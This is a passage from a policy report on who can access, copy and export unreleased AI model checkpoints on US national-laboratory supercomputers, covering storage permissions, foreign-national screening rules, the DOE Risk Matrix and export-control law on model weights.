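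When ALCF enabled sharing for all active projects on Eagle and a sister file system, Grand, it assured users in *Community Data Sharing Now Active* that nothing would become public unless an investigator acted. Only the investigator can create a shared collection. The investigator can then appoint an access manager, who may add other people and doesn't need an ALCF account, so someone the laboratory has never registered as a user can control who reads a folder.

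Guests act under the investigator's identity. They can read only what the investigator can read, and any file they write appears to belong to the investigator. If a guest copied a checkpoint, Argonne's file system would attribute the access to the investigator. Globus may have its own record of the transfer, but ALCF's documentation does not guarantee one.

### Regulated data at Argonne

Argonne's data policy forbids personal information, health data and several kinds of controlled information unless the investigator and ALCF's leadership approve and document the use. It currently prohibits export-controlled codes outright, and it includes nothing like Oak Ridge's protected enclave.

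The veterans' health project has time on Aurora as well as Frontier, so these rules affect it. The team could use Aurora without patient records, perhaps to test how fast its software runs on public text. Copying a partly trained model to Aurora would be harder to justify, because Aurora's ordinary storage has none of Arx's protections. The policy does not cover this case, so the investigator and ALCF's leadership would have to decide whether the weights count as health data.

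Argonne's list of prohibited data does not include ordinary commercial secrets. A company could keep an unreleased checkpoint on Flare under the same default settings as every other project, and would be responsible for tightening them.

### What officials may copy and disclose

Users at both centres accept a standard government notice before using the machines. It states that the system is federal property and that users have no expectation of privacy. Authorized people may intercept, record, copy and inspect any file on it, and may disclose files to laboratory staff, the Department of Energy, law enforcement and "authorized officials of other agencies, both domestic and foreign". The laboratory or the department decides when to do this, and using the system counts as consent.

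Notices like this exist mainly to let investigators examine a government computer without a dispute over the user's privacy. An official seems very unlikely to use one to collect AI models. But the wording has no exception for proprietary data, and OLCF includes the whole notice in its rules for sensitive projects, so a company that pays full price to keep its weights private still consents to official inspection of them.

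The notice covers more files than the government's data rights under the user agreements, because it applies regardless of who made the file or how much the user paid. But it allows disclosure only to officials.

OLCF's policy guide gives similar rights to UT-Battelle, which may read any file and pass information to investigators without telling the user. Authorized individuals and agencies can keep their access for three years after the user's own access ends. By then Oak Ridge will usually have deleted the checkpoint from its disks, so the continued access mostly covers earlier copies and whatever remains in logs.

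### After the project ends

When a project at Oak Ridge ends, its team has 30 days to collect its files, but the files can remain longer. Those on Orion are subject to the usual 90-day limit, and those on Kronos stay for 90 days, after which OLCF may delete them. After the first 30 days, the team needs an extension to retrieve its model, but administrators can still read it.

Argonne keeps files longer. When a project ends, ALCF cuts its quota to zero so that nobody can add files, and it removes access to the project folder after 180 days. Our team could also have copied checkpoints to Argonne's tape archive, which keeps data for two years. ALCF does not move project files there automatically.

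Argonne's quota rules also give teams a small reason to keep old files while the project is running. A project that uses less than half of its storage quota after six months may lose some of that quota, so a team that promptly deleted its old checkpoints could have less room for the next run. On Orion, by contrast, a team must act to keep an old checkpoint.

The table lists who can read our team's checkpoint under the default settings. Administrators with root access can read it in every row.

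| Machine | Stage | Where the file is | Who can read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | While a job is saving | Drives inside the nodes | The user running the job | Normally only during the job |
| Frontier | Between jobs | Project Work on Orion | All project members | 90 days after last use |
| Frontier | Private copy | Member Work on Orion | One member; another user if the investigator has it reassigned | 90 days after last use |
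| Frontier | Shared with other projects | World Work on Orion | Every account on the system | 90 days after last use |
| Frontier | Archived | Project folder on Kronos | All project members, if the code is 770 | Up to 90 days after the project ends |
| Frontier | Protected project | Project folder on Arx | Members of that protected project | 90 days after last use |
| Aurora | While a job is saving | DAOS pool | Project members | Until the team deletes it or ALCF rebuilds the system |
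| Aurora | Between jobs | Project folder on Flare | Project members; possibly every account on the system | About six months after the project ends |
| Polaris | Shared with outsiders | Project folder on Eagle | Anyone the investigator admits, including the public | While the folder and the investigator's account are active |
| Aurora | Archived | Argonne's tape archive | Depends on the permissions the team sets | Two years |

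## How foreign users are screened

Under the default settings at both centres, anyone who joins a project can usually read its checkpoints, so it matters a good deal who gets an account. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), or Order 142.3C, contains the rules for screening foreign applicants. The department approved it on 31 March 2026 to replace a January 2021 version.

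The Order binds the contractors at Oak Ridge and Argonne only through their operating contracts. The department's contracting officers add the Order's contractor requirements to each contract, and any earlier version stays in force until they do. ALCF's account pages cite Order 142.3 as part of Argonne's contract but omit the letter that identifies the version. The department updated a group of laboratory directives on 7 August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), but guidance that Berkeley Lab (2026) revised two weeks later still relies on 142.3C. Anyone who already had approval in March keeps it until the next renewal, so some Frontier and Aurora users probably still hold approvals from the older process.

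### Who counts as foreign and whether remote login counts

The Order assigns each foreign national, including permanent residents, to a country based on their birthplace, citizenship, employer or the organization they represent. If these differ, the country with the strictest rules applies. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai therefore counts as a national of China, as does a French citizen who works for a Chinese university. A naturalized US citizen born in Shanghai does not count as a foreign national.

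Logging in from abroad counts as access. The Order defines an access request as seeking permission to enter a site or to use the department's information or technologies, and adds that this "includes remote access". Its definition of technology covers the use of scientific equipment, which fits a supercomputer well. The Order exempts unclassified activities outside the United States, but this probably doesn't cover a user in Munich, because the computer is in Illinois or Tennessee. ALCF settles the question for Aurora by requiring every non-US citizen to get authorization before using its systems. Other laboratories have some discretion. Berkeley Lab applies the rules to off-site users differently depending on the systems and information they use.

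The definition could also cover people who never go through the account process. A collaborator abroad who downloads a checkpoint from an Argonne project folder shared through Globus has remote access to technical information that the contractor holds. The Order exempts information on non-sensitive subjects if it is already public or if somebody has documented that it will be published. A dataset awaiting release would qualify, but a checkpoint whose makers have not decided whether to publish it probably would not. It is less clear whether the department would regard a university's model as the department's own information, although its broad rights in data from free projects make that easier to argue.

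### Applying for an Aurora account

Suppose a US university team with time on Aurora wants to add a German engineer who works in Munich and a Chinese postdoctoral researcher at the university. Both first follow the steps in ALCF's *Request an account*, choosing their project, naming their employer and entering their citizenship. Because neither is a US citizen, both must also provide a passport number, US immigration documents and a CV, and complete form ANL-593, Argonne's Foreign National Access Request. The engineer has no US immigration documents, and there are no separate instructions for people who live abroad. Presumably the passport and CV are enough, since the Order's rule on immigration status concerns people at the department's sites.

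The project's principal investigator approves the account first. ALCF's *Account Sponsorship & Retention Policy* makes the investigator responsible for confirming that applicants are who they claim to be and prohibits "rubber stamp" approvals. The investigator can be a foreign national, and under Argonne's May 2026 addendum, a proxy can also approve foreign members. But a US citizen must make the formal decision under the Order. The head of the department's local office holds this authority and can delegate it to the laboratory director, who can assign it to other employees. Those employees cannot delegate it further.

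A request under the Order must identify the information or technology the person will use, whether the subject is sensitive, what the person will do, which departmental program benefits, and the start and end dates. A team training a model could mention its checkpoints in the request, but the Order does not require a list of files. Berkeley Lab summarizes "sensitive" as covering export-controlled subjects, research areas that the department has graded as restricted, and a few kinds of controlled information, such as computer vulnerabilities. A model does not meet that definition simply because its makers want to keep it private.

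The engineer's CV must cover every job since the age of 18, every academic institution and every degree, without gaps in the past ten years. The researcher fills in a longer questionnaire, because China is one of the five countries whose nationals face stricter reviews, which the department calls countries of risk. It asks for:

- ten years of work history, the current supervisor's contact details and, for a recent PhD, the advisor's;
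- all publications with their co-authors, all patents, and the journals for which the person has reviewed papers;
- who is paying for the person's work in the United States, and any money from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years, including through programs that recruit scientists;
- service in such a country's military, intelligence or security forces, and close relatives who work for its government.

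Both applicants sign a statement that their answers are complete and accurate, and false answers carry criminal penalties. The questionnaire could help an investigator trace a person's connections, but it depends on honest answers, and somebody sent to steal a model would have reason to lie. If the laboratory learns something relevant, it has to check the answers against that information.

Argonne keeps these requests in its own database, FAVOR, which sends them to the department's Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), according to *Hosting 101*, a guide from Argonne's X-ray facility, the Advanced Photon Source. Only US citizens can open FACTS. The laboratory must record its approval there by the person's first day of access, and record how the access ended within 15 days of the last day.

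Under the Order, each foreign national also has a host, an employee who is responsible for the person's conduct and understands the work well enough to follow it. This works better for on-site visitors than for remote users. A host is unlikely to notice a remote user copying a checkpoint, because users routinely copy files as part of their work.

### When the records check takes place

The main security step is an indices check, in which the department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence asks other US agencies whether they hold information on the person. A clean result means only that the agencies found nothing. The engineer probably does not need the check, because the Order waives it for people from non-sensitive countries working on non-sensitive subjects in ordinary areas. The department's list of sensitive countries is not public, but Germany is very unlikely to be on it.

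The Chinese researcher must wait for the check before using Aurora. The Order recommends submitting the request at least 45 days ahead. Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days, reports that reviews take almost that long, and offers no faster route for people from sensitive countries. These waits are fairly new. *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign National* (Young, 2025), a message to users of the department's Jefferson Lab in Virginia, announced that the vetting period for countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism had grown from seven days to 45. The checks would have to finish before arrival, "with no exceptions".

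The Order lets a laboratory rely on a counterintelligence consultation instead of a completed check if the head of the department's local office and a senior counterintelligence officer agree that the circumstances are exceptional. This exception does not apply to hiring.

A laboratory may grant access to a user from one of the other countries on the sensitive list before completing the check, if the user is doing research under a user agreement at an Office of Science facility. The Order requires counterintelligence officers to advise on requests from these countries before approval, but only for access that is not at a user facility. Such a user can therefore start work with the laboratory's approval before the check is complete and without counterintelligence advice, although a laboratory may be stricter.

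A new member could copy a model's weights before the check is finished. At 1 gigabyte a second, copying the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-weight model would take less than two and a half minutes. If the check later turned up a problem, the laboratory could close the account but could not recover the copy.

Foreign users applying to use Frontier or Aurora under a user agreement must meet the Order's requirements. Oak Ridge also has its own bar on some nationalities.

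| Applicant's country | Background document | Records check | Who can give final approval | Longest single approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the sensitive list | CV | Not needed unless the subject is sensitive | Local office or laboratory | Four years, or two for a sensitive subject |
| Other country on the sensitive list | CV | Can finish after access begins, unless the subject is sensitive | Local office or laboratory | Two years |
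| Country of risk | Questionnaire | Before access | Local office or laboratory | Two years |
| State sponsor of terrorism | Questionnaire | Before access | Secretary of Energy or a senior deputy; local office or laboratory for US permanent residents | Two years |

Some countries, such as Iran and North Korea, are in both of the last two groups, and the strictest rules apply to them.

### Renewal and new information

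A foreign user's access at Argonne has two expiry dates. The account lasts a year, and form 593 expires separately, after up to two years for a long assignment, according to the Advanced Photon Source. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) warns users before either date, and the investigator has to approve both renewals. If nobody acts, ALCF disables the account, then deletes it and its home folder after at least 90 more days. A checkpoint in the project folder stays available to the rest of the team.

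The records check is valid for two years, and FACTS automatically requests a new one if the person's approval lasts longer. Between checks, much of the screening depends on users reporting changes themselves. Foreign nationals must report a change of employer within 30 days. A German citizen who took a job with a Chinese company, for example, would move into the country-of-risk group.

If the laboratory learns something worrying about a current user, it has 30 days to decide whether to suspend, revoke or continue the access. If it suspends the account, it has another 45 days to make a final decision. The laboratory can suspend someone on the first day, but the rule also lets it leave the account open for weeks while it considers the concern, and the user could still copy the project's latest checkpoint during that time.

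### The user-facility exemption

The most important rule for outside AI teams concerns the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, the department's list of unclassified research topics graded by the harm that could come from sharing them with countries of risk. Red topics are restricted, yellow topics need monitoring and green topics need no extra controls. Normally, when a national of a country of risk seeks access to a red topic, the department's local office must agree to take the request further, or it ends there. The laboratory then has to explain how the access benefits the United States, counterintelligence staff do a deeper background check, and an under secretary in Washington or a delegate makes the final decision.

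Requests to do research under a user agreement at Office of Science user facilities "are exempt from the review requirements related to the S&T Risk Matrix", provided the laboratory is not run by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The exemption covers Frontier and Aurora. The Order's other requirements still apply, so the Chinese researcher in the example needs the questionnaire, the records check and the laboratory's approval, but the laboratory does not have to send the request to Washington because of the topic.

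The exemption depends on the person's contract, not on the files they can read. Suppose an Argonne employee and a university researcher, both Chinese citizens, work on the same model on Aurora and share one project folder. If the model were in a red area, the employee would need the enhanced review and the researcher would not, because only the researcher works under a user agreement. This difference would matter in several INCITE projects that train large models, where laboratory staff work alongside people from universities.

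The wording also covers paying users, because it refers to "a User Agreement" without distinguishing non-proprietary agreements from proprietary ones. A foreign employee of a company training a confidential model on Frontier would therefore be exempt.

One part of the Order seems to limit the exemption. Every request has to state whether its subject is sensitive, and red topics are sensitive by definition, so a laboratory probably could not answer without consulting the Matrix. If it finds that a topic is red, anyone from a sensitive country must have the records check before getting access. On this reading, the exemption removes the enhanced review and the decision in Washington, but the laboratory still has to determine whether a topic is restricted. The Order does not settle the question, and laboratories may handle it differently.

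### How the Risk Matrix grades large models

The exemption matters only if AI models can be rated red. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026) took effect in April 2026, after a revision that focused on AI. It covers six fields: quantum technology, high-performance computing, AI, batteries, biotechnology and particle accelerators. The AI section has tables for fundamental technology, data and models.

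None of these tables has a row for model weights or a threshold for model size or training compute. The section defines a model as a structure whose parameters or weights are learned from data, but it grades models by what they are for. A generative model (one that produces text, molecules or other new data) is green if it imitates data from a green field. It is yellow if it imitates data from a yellow field, if its output would be yellow, or if it enables a capability that is yellow elsewhere in the Matrix. Similar rules apply to surrogate models and AI agents. A chatbot with 400 billion weights can therefore be green while a small model trained on sensitive battery data is yellow.

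Under the Matrix, the 2026 INCITE projects get mostly mild grades. The biotechnology tables list designing enzymes and binding proteins for pre-commercial research as green, which would probably cover BioM3. The Matrix also lists using generative AI to discover antivirals as green, which suggests the same grade for FeNNix-Bio's work on antibiotics, at least until a drug is close to clinical trials. AuroraGPT is harder to grade because a general science model has no single field. Its training data may be green while some of its answers are yellow, and the reviewers would have to decide which of the two sets the grade.

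The veterans' health model shows that these grades are a poor guide to how much protection a checkpoint needs. The green column includes AI systems that use high-performance computing to inform clinical decisions, despite the risk that they have memorized patient records. The Matrix is meant to protect US economic and international competitiveness, and it deliberately leaves security concerns such as dual-use technology to other rules. Health privacy rules have to protect the veterans' health model, and a green grade does not justify relaxing them.

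A model's grade can also change during training. Under the Matrix, a topic becomes red because of what a technology can already do, not because of the performance a project hopes to reach. An early checkpoint could therefore be green and the finished model yellow, even though a thief could continue training the early one. Under the guidance, reviewers should watch for models whose abilities go well beyond their training data, but they must judge for themselves what terms such as "order of magnitude" improvement mean.

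The published tables have only green and yellow columns for every field, including AI, although the introduction refers to red, yellow and green tables. The department may well have left the red column out of the public version. In the quantum tables, for instance, the yellow entry stops at computing systems of 20,000 qubits, which suggests that a stricter grade begins above that. The public tables don't show whether any kind of AI model is red. Yellow topics do not require the enhanced review for anyone, so if no kind is red, the exemption currently makes no difference to a team training an AI model unless its application falls in a red part of another field.

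The Matrix treats access to the computers separately from the research topic. Its guidance on high-performance computing says that a large award of time can give a competitive advantage even if the work is not sensitive. It describes supercomputer users as "neither physical visitors nor employees" and recommends multi-factor login and some background screening for foreign nationals. It reports that all the department's supercomputers already have these measures. It also lets facilities restrict who becomes a system administrator based on how sensitive their data is. Screening administrators matters more for custody than screening any single user because administrators have root access.

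### Barred nationalities

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 separately bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from entering the facilities of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The ban also covers weapons production plants and sites that directly support nuclear propulsion for the Navy. The Secretary of Energy, or the head of the nuclear security agency for its own sites, can make case-by-case exceptions but must certify to Congress that each one serves national security. Belarus is a country of risk, but the ban does not apply to it.

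The ban does not name Oak Ridge National Laboratory or Argonne, and it almost certainly does not apply to Frontier or Aurora. The phrase about naval propulsion is broad enough to leave a little doubt about sites that do some work for the Navy. But the Order provides for users from countries of risk at Office of Science facilities, which would make little sense if the ban covered their laboratories. The ban does cover the Y-12 National Security Complex, a separate weapons plant in the city of Oak Ridge.

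Oak Ridge's computing facility has its own ban on applicants from certain countries, based on export rules for computers, but its documents list different countries. The September 2024 agreement that principal investigators sign denies accounts to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The facility's policy guide adds Sudan, as does the user agreement of ExCL, another computing facility at the laboratory. The United States removed Sudan from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in December 2020, so the longer list is probably outdated. A Sudanese applicant could get a different answer depending on which document the staff consult. Neither the principal investigators' agreement nor the policy guide specifies whether the ban covers US permanent residents.

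China, Russia and Belarus are on neither list. A Chinese citizen can therefore get an account on Frontier after passing the records check, while an Iranian with the same job and university cannot. ALCF's account instructions for Aurora list no barred countries. Under the Order, an Iranian applicant who is not a permanent resident would need final approval from the Secretary of Energy or a senior deputy, so Argonne probably admits very few such applicants.

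Oak Ridge's policy guide also forbids work on the lab's computers "on behalf of" nationals of the listed countries, so a team cannot have an American student run an Iranian colleague's training jobs. The rule covers only use of the computers, not a checkpoint that the team has already copied to its own university. Export-control law may still apply to that copy, including when the colleague is in the United States.

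### The dispute over open access

The department defends its current approach by arguing that careful screening lets American science keep the benefits of foreign talent. Jeremy Ison, chief of staff to the department's under secretary for science, made this case to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in July 2026. "The goal is not to close off American scientists," he said, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. Ison wanted collaboration to be transparent and accountable, and he presented the Risk Matrix as a way to give officials a common view of how sensitive the work is before they decide on access. This is a good argument for the Matrix, but it fits the user-facility exemption badly because the exemption removes the Matrix review from those decisions.

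The U.S. Department of Energy gives more direct reasons in its notes to the Matrix. American supercomputing has gained from open-source software, foreign collaborators and a large pool of recruits, and the department warns about the drawbacks of an isolated national research base. For AI, the guiding principle is that steady, expected progress in techniques is best made in public, because that speeds up the whole field. Most users of Frontier and Aurora also intend to publish, so reviewing their topics in Washington would delay them by months to protect results that anyone could soon read.

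This reasoning is weaker when a team publishes a paper but withholds the model's weights, and weaker still when a company pays for confidentiality. An exemption limited to users who do not pay would preserve most of the benefits the department describes. If it also required a review when a team planned to withhold its weights, it would match the risk more closely.

Some members of Congress object to the access itself. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that thousands of visits and research assignments exposed the laboratories to Beijing, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). The department's data showed more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. The senators also cited China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, and have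 introduced the GATE Act, which would limit access for people from adversary countries. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, also raised research security at the July hearing, naming "sensitive AI" among the research that China's military must not be able to exploit.

The senators' argument is somewhat persuasive for model checkpoints. A background check looks at a person's past, but a law that can compel cooperation creates a risk even if that person has a clean record. However, the number of visits is weak evidence about theft, and it may have little relevance to supercomputers, whose users seldom need to visit. Judging the exposure on Frontier and Aurora would require figures on remote accounts by nationality and on how often anyone misused one.

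A stricter proposal followed in August 2026. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), citing the Washington Free Beacon, reported that lawmakers had drafted a bill to bar citizens of Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories. Zakharova (2026), writing for the Russian state broadcaster's Vesti site, added that only the Secretary of Energy could allow exceptions, with the agreement of counterintelligence officials and 30 days' notice. The bill would cover Oak Ridge and Argonne, which the present ban does not. Its effect on their supercomputers would depend on whether it treated remote login as access, as the Order does, or only barred entry to the buildings.

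## Export-control law and unreleased model weights

Even after a user is approved for an account, export-control law may require them to get a government license before giving a file to someone abroad or to a foreign colleague in the same office. As of December 2026, no export rule specifically covers model weights, so most checkpoints on Frontier and Aurora can be shared with most people without a license. One rule specifically covered them until 19 November, though nobody enforced it. For 18 days in June, the government also required the AI company Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models.

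### What counts as an export

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover goods, software and technology, where "technology" means roughly the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. BIS keeps a list of items that need a license for some destinations, and each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that is subject to the regulations but matches no entry is classified as EAR99. It generally needs no license unless it is going to an embargoed country such as Cuba, to a person or organization on the government's restricted lists, or to certain military and weapons uses. The State Department has a separate list for arms, and other agencies control nuclear technology.

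Sending an item out of the United States, including over the internet, is an export, so an engineer in Munich who downloads a checkpoint from Oak Ridge has taken part in one. A section of the regulations quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

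Unlike the Department of Energy's test, this one does not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons or consider birthplace. A release to a Canadian citizen born in Shanghai, for example, counts as a deemed export to Canada. A laboratory's list of foreign project members is therefore only a rough guide to which of them could receive a deemed export.

A "release" has to reveal the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" does not. On that reading, a foreign team member with access to the project folder has not received the weights until they open or copy a checkpoint. But a team on Aurora might be unable to prove that nobody opened a checkpoint, because ALCF keeps no audit trail.

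Encryption can also take a transfer outside the rules. Sending a checkpoint to a foreign server, such as a backup in Germany, is not an export if the team encrypts it end to end to an approved standard, keeps the key, and does not store the file in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Encryption would not help with a training run like the one that linked Frontier to Dutch and Finnish supercomputers. The central server has to read the weights to average them, so every round would be an export if the model were private.

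### Published material and fundamental research

Section 734.7 of the regulations, one of two exemptions that matter for AI teams, exempts technology and software that the public can get without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting weights on an open website qualifies. So does sending a manuscript or dataset to co-authors or reviewers, intending to make it public if a journal accepts it. It is less clear whether a release qualifies if the developer must approve each person who downloads it, or if the license forbids users to share copies.

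The second, section 734.8, covers fundamental research. It goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting technology from American universities. Its policy was to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify whatever had to stay secret. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's guidance for applicants quotes the directive's definition of fundamental research as research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development.

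Section 734.8 covers files as well as papers. Technology or software that arises during fundamental research, and that the researchers intend to publish, is not subject to the regulations. Researchers meet the test of intention to the extent that they are free to publish without restriction. A university team that has not yet decided whether to release its weights therefore probably qualifies, provided that no sponsor or partner can stop it from doing so. The checkpoints of undecided teams most need attention, so this reading settles many cases.

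A national laboratory can review its own scientists' work before publication without voiding the exemption, because the rule allows such review at federally funded research centers, which include Oak Ridge and Argonne. This covers most INCITE projects that train large models, since laboratory staff lead them. The exemption applies only to what the research produces. If a company lends a team its private model to fine-tune, the borrowed weights remain subject to export controls whatever the team plans to do with the result.

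The veterans' health model is hard to classify. Its team is not free to post weights that might reproduce patient records, so the weights probably fail the freedom-to-publish test. But research stops being fundamental only when it is restricted for proprietary or national security reasons, and privacy is neither. The weights would most likely be EAR99, and health privacy law would provide nearly all their protection.

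### The weights control of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the first export control written for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on AI chips. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

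The threshold could also rise. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) excluded from the entry any model trained with less computing than would be needed to match the most capable published model. Each more capable published model would therefore have removed some closed models from the entry's coverage.

The rule required a license to export the weights of models above the threshold to any destination. BIS would presume against approval for organizations headquartered outside a group made up of the United States and 18 allies and partners. The group included Germany and France but not Hungary or Israel, which both have investigators on current INCITE projects. Organizations headquartered in the group could receive weights without a license if they stored them in a facility that met specified security guidelines. Deemed exports to these organizations' regular,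 permanent employees were also exempt, so a US company's Chinese staff could have kept working on its models. A visiting student or short-term collaborator might not have qualified.

Under one passage, helping to train a covered model for a customer from outside the group was a red flag for companies that sell computing services, and they should find out whether the customer meant to export the model. The passage also covered "other computing products or services", which could include a government supercomputer.

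The rule would have made little difference at Oak Ridge or Argonne. All the Frontier time that INCITE awarded for 2026 would reach only about three quarters of the threshold. AuroraGPT's whole award for the year, used on a single run, would reach about an eighth. The rule would have mattered mainly to a company that uploaded a private model it had trained past the threshold elsewhere.

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply. In May 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS announced this in a press release, which does not change the Code of Federal Regulations, so the entry on model weights remained in force. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to weigh the risk of not complying. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth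 Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release counted as a rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that BIS had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the entry for model weights. The new rule took effect on publication, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

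The same document tightens control over computing time. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. At its peak 16-bit speed, each Frontier GPU counts for about 3,060 units, so some 490 nodes, about a twentieth of the machine, would reach the limit. The rule doesn't apply to Frontier because its chips aren't being exported, but the threshold suggests how much computing now worries the government. An average INCITE award on Frontier would run 490 nodes for about two months.

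### The letter to Anthropic

In 2026, export lawyers complained mainly about a different decision, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 12 June letter to Anthropic. The letter required a license before the company exported its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or gave any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort users by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

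The government then lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license. The letter's wording, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), included deemed exports. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also covered deemed exports. The June requirement therefore no longer applies to these or any other weights.

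While it was in force, the letter covered weights, because a person who receives a model's weights has received the model. It also covered much more. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated remote use of a model as a release, although BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

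The lawyers also objected to the legal basis. Commerce relied partly on a provision about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a license for every foreign person worldwide. It identified no controlled product that the models' information would help someone make. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Kessler disagreed, telling a House hearing in July that the June controls had gone through no interagency review and had needed none, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

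The episode matters to a team on Frontier because Commerce can send the same kind of letter again, which BIS calls an "is informed" letter. It goes privately to one organization, takes effect at once, and can cover an item that appears on no public list. A team could therefore check every published rule and still not know that a partner company had received one. The letter can restrict only items that are subject to the regulations, which excludes published weights and weights from fundamental research that the team is free to publish. Now that the weights entry is gone, protection from these letters may be the most useful thing the exemptions provide to an AI team.

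A broader control could also return. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS might set technical thresholds and put the models that meet them in a holding category for items without a permanent entry. Such a control could do little about models already in circulation, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A licensing system might also conflict with the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

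### What each centre checks

Oak Ridge reviews the project description in every application against Commerce and State Department rules. If it finds that a project is export-controlled, the principal investigator must work with the laboratory's Export Control Group, which sets conditions for that project. The investigator must also report changes in scope, which lets the laboratory reassess the project later. OLCF has the same arrangement for industrial investigators.

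The review takes place before any weights exist. Under the application guidance, investigators must supply an ECCN, or a category under another agency's rules, for all software that is not open source. This works for a simulation program the team already has, but much less well for a model the team will create, because nobody yet knows what that model will be able to do. Investigators are also responsible for knowing whether a project "uses or generates" restricted information, so in practice they have to notice if the finished model is more sensitive than the description suggested.

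Argonne's data policy bans export-controlled codes in a passage about licensed software. Computational scientists usually use "code" to mean a program, and a file of weights is not obviously one. A separate passage makes investigators, and the ALCF staff who work with them, responsible for knowing whether a project generates information that falls under export control. The policy describes no review by export specialists and gives ALCF's support address for questions. ALCF must also be using "export-controlled" to mean something narrower than "subject to the regulations", because almost every unpublished commercial program is at least EAR99, and a literal ban would exclude most industrial users.

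### Three checkpoints under the law as it stands

The table gives the likely answers in December 2026 for the US university team from the discussion of accounts, which has a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in the United States and a German engineer in Munich, and for a start-up whose staff includes two such people. It assumes that the model's subject matter does not match any entry on the control list.

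| Checkpoint | Subject to the export rules? | The researcher copies it in the United States | The engineer downloads it in Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has promised to publish the weights | No | No license | No license |
| A company will keep it private | Yes, as EAR99 | Deemed export to China, normally without a license | Export to Germany, normally without a license |
| The team cancels publication midway | Yes, from the date of the decision | Normally no license before or after | Normally no license before or after |

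The university team has a free award and has committed to posting its final weights, so section 734.8 applies and the team can share checkpoints with both colleagues throughout the run. The commitment needs to cover the weights. A team that plans to publish only a paper, or a website that returns the model's predictions, has a weaker case for relying on section 734.8.

Intermediate checkpoints are a harder case because the team may never mean to release them, and on a strict reading such files are not intended for publication. The better reading is that they are, because the team remains free to publish each one and an early checkpoint arises during the same research as the finished model. This argument would be stronger if the project's data plan allowed release of intermediate checkpoints, and stronger still if the team released a few, as the Huginn team did.

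The start-up keeps its model's weights secret for commercial reasons, so the fundamental-research exemption is not available. This is true whether the company pays full price for its node-hours or uses the cheaper industrial terms. The weights are subject to the regulations, but no entry specifically covers them now that ECCN 4E091 is gone.

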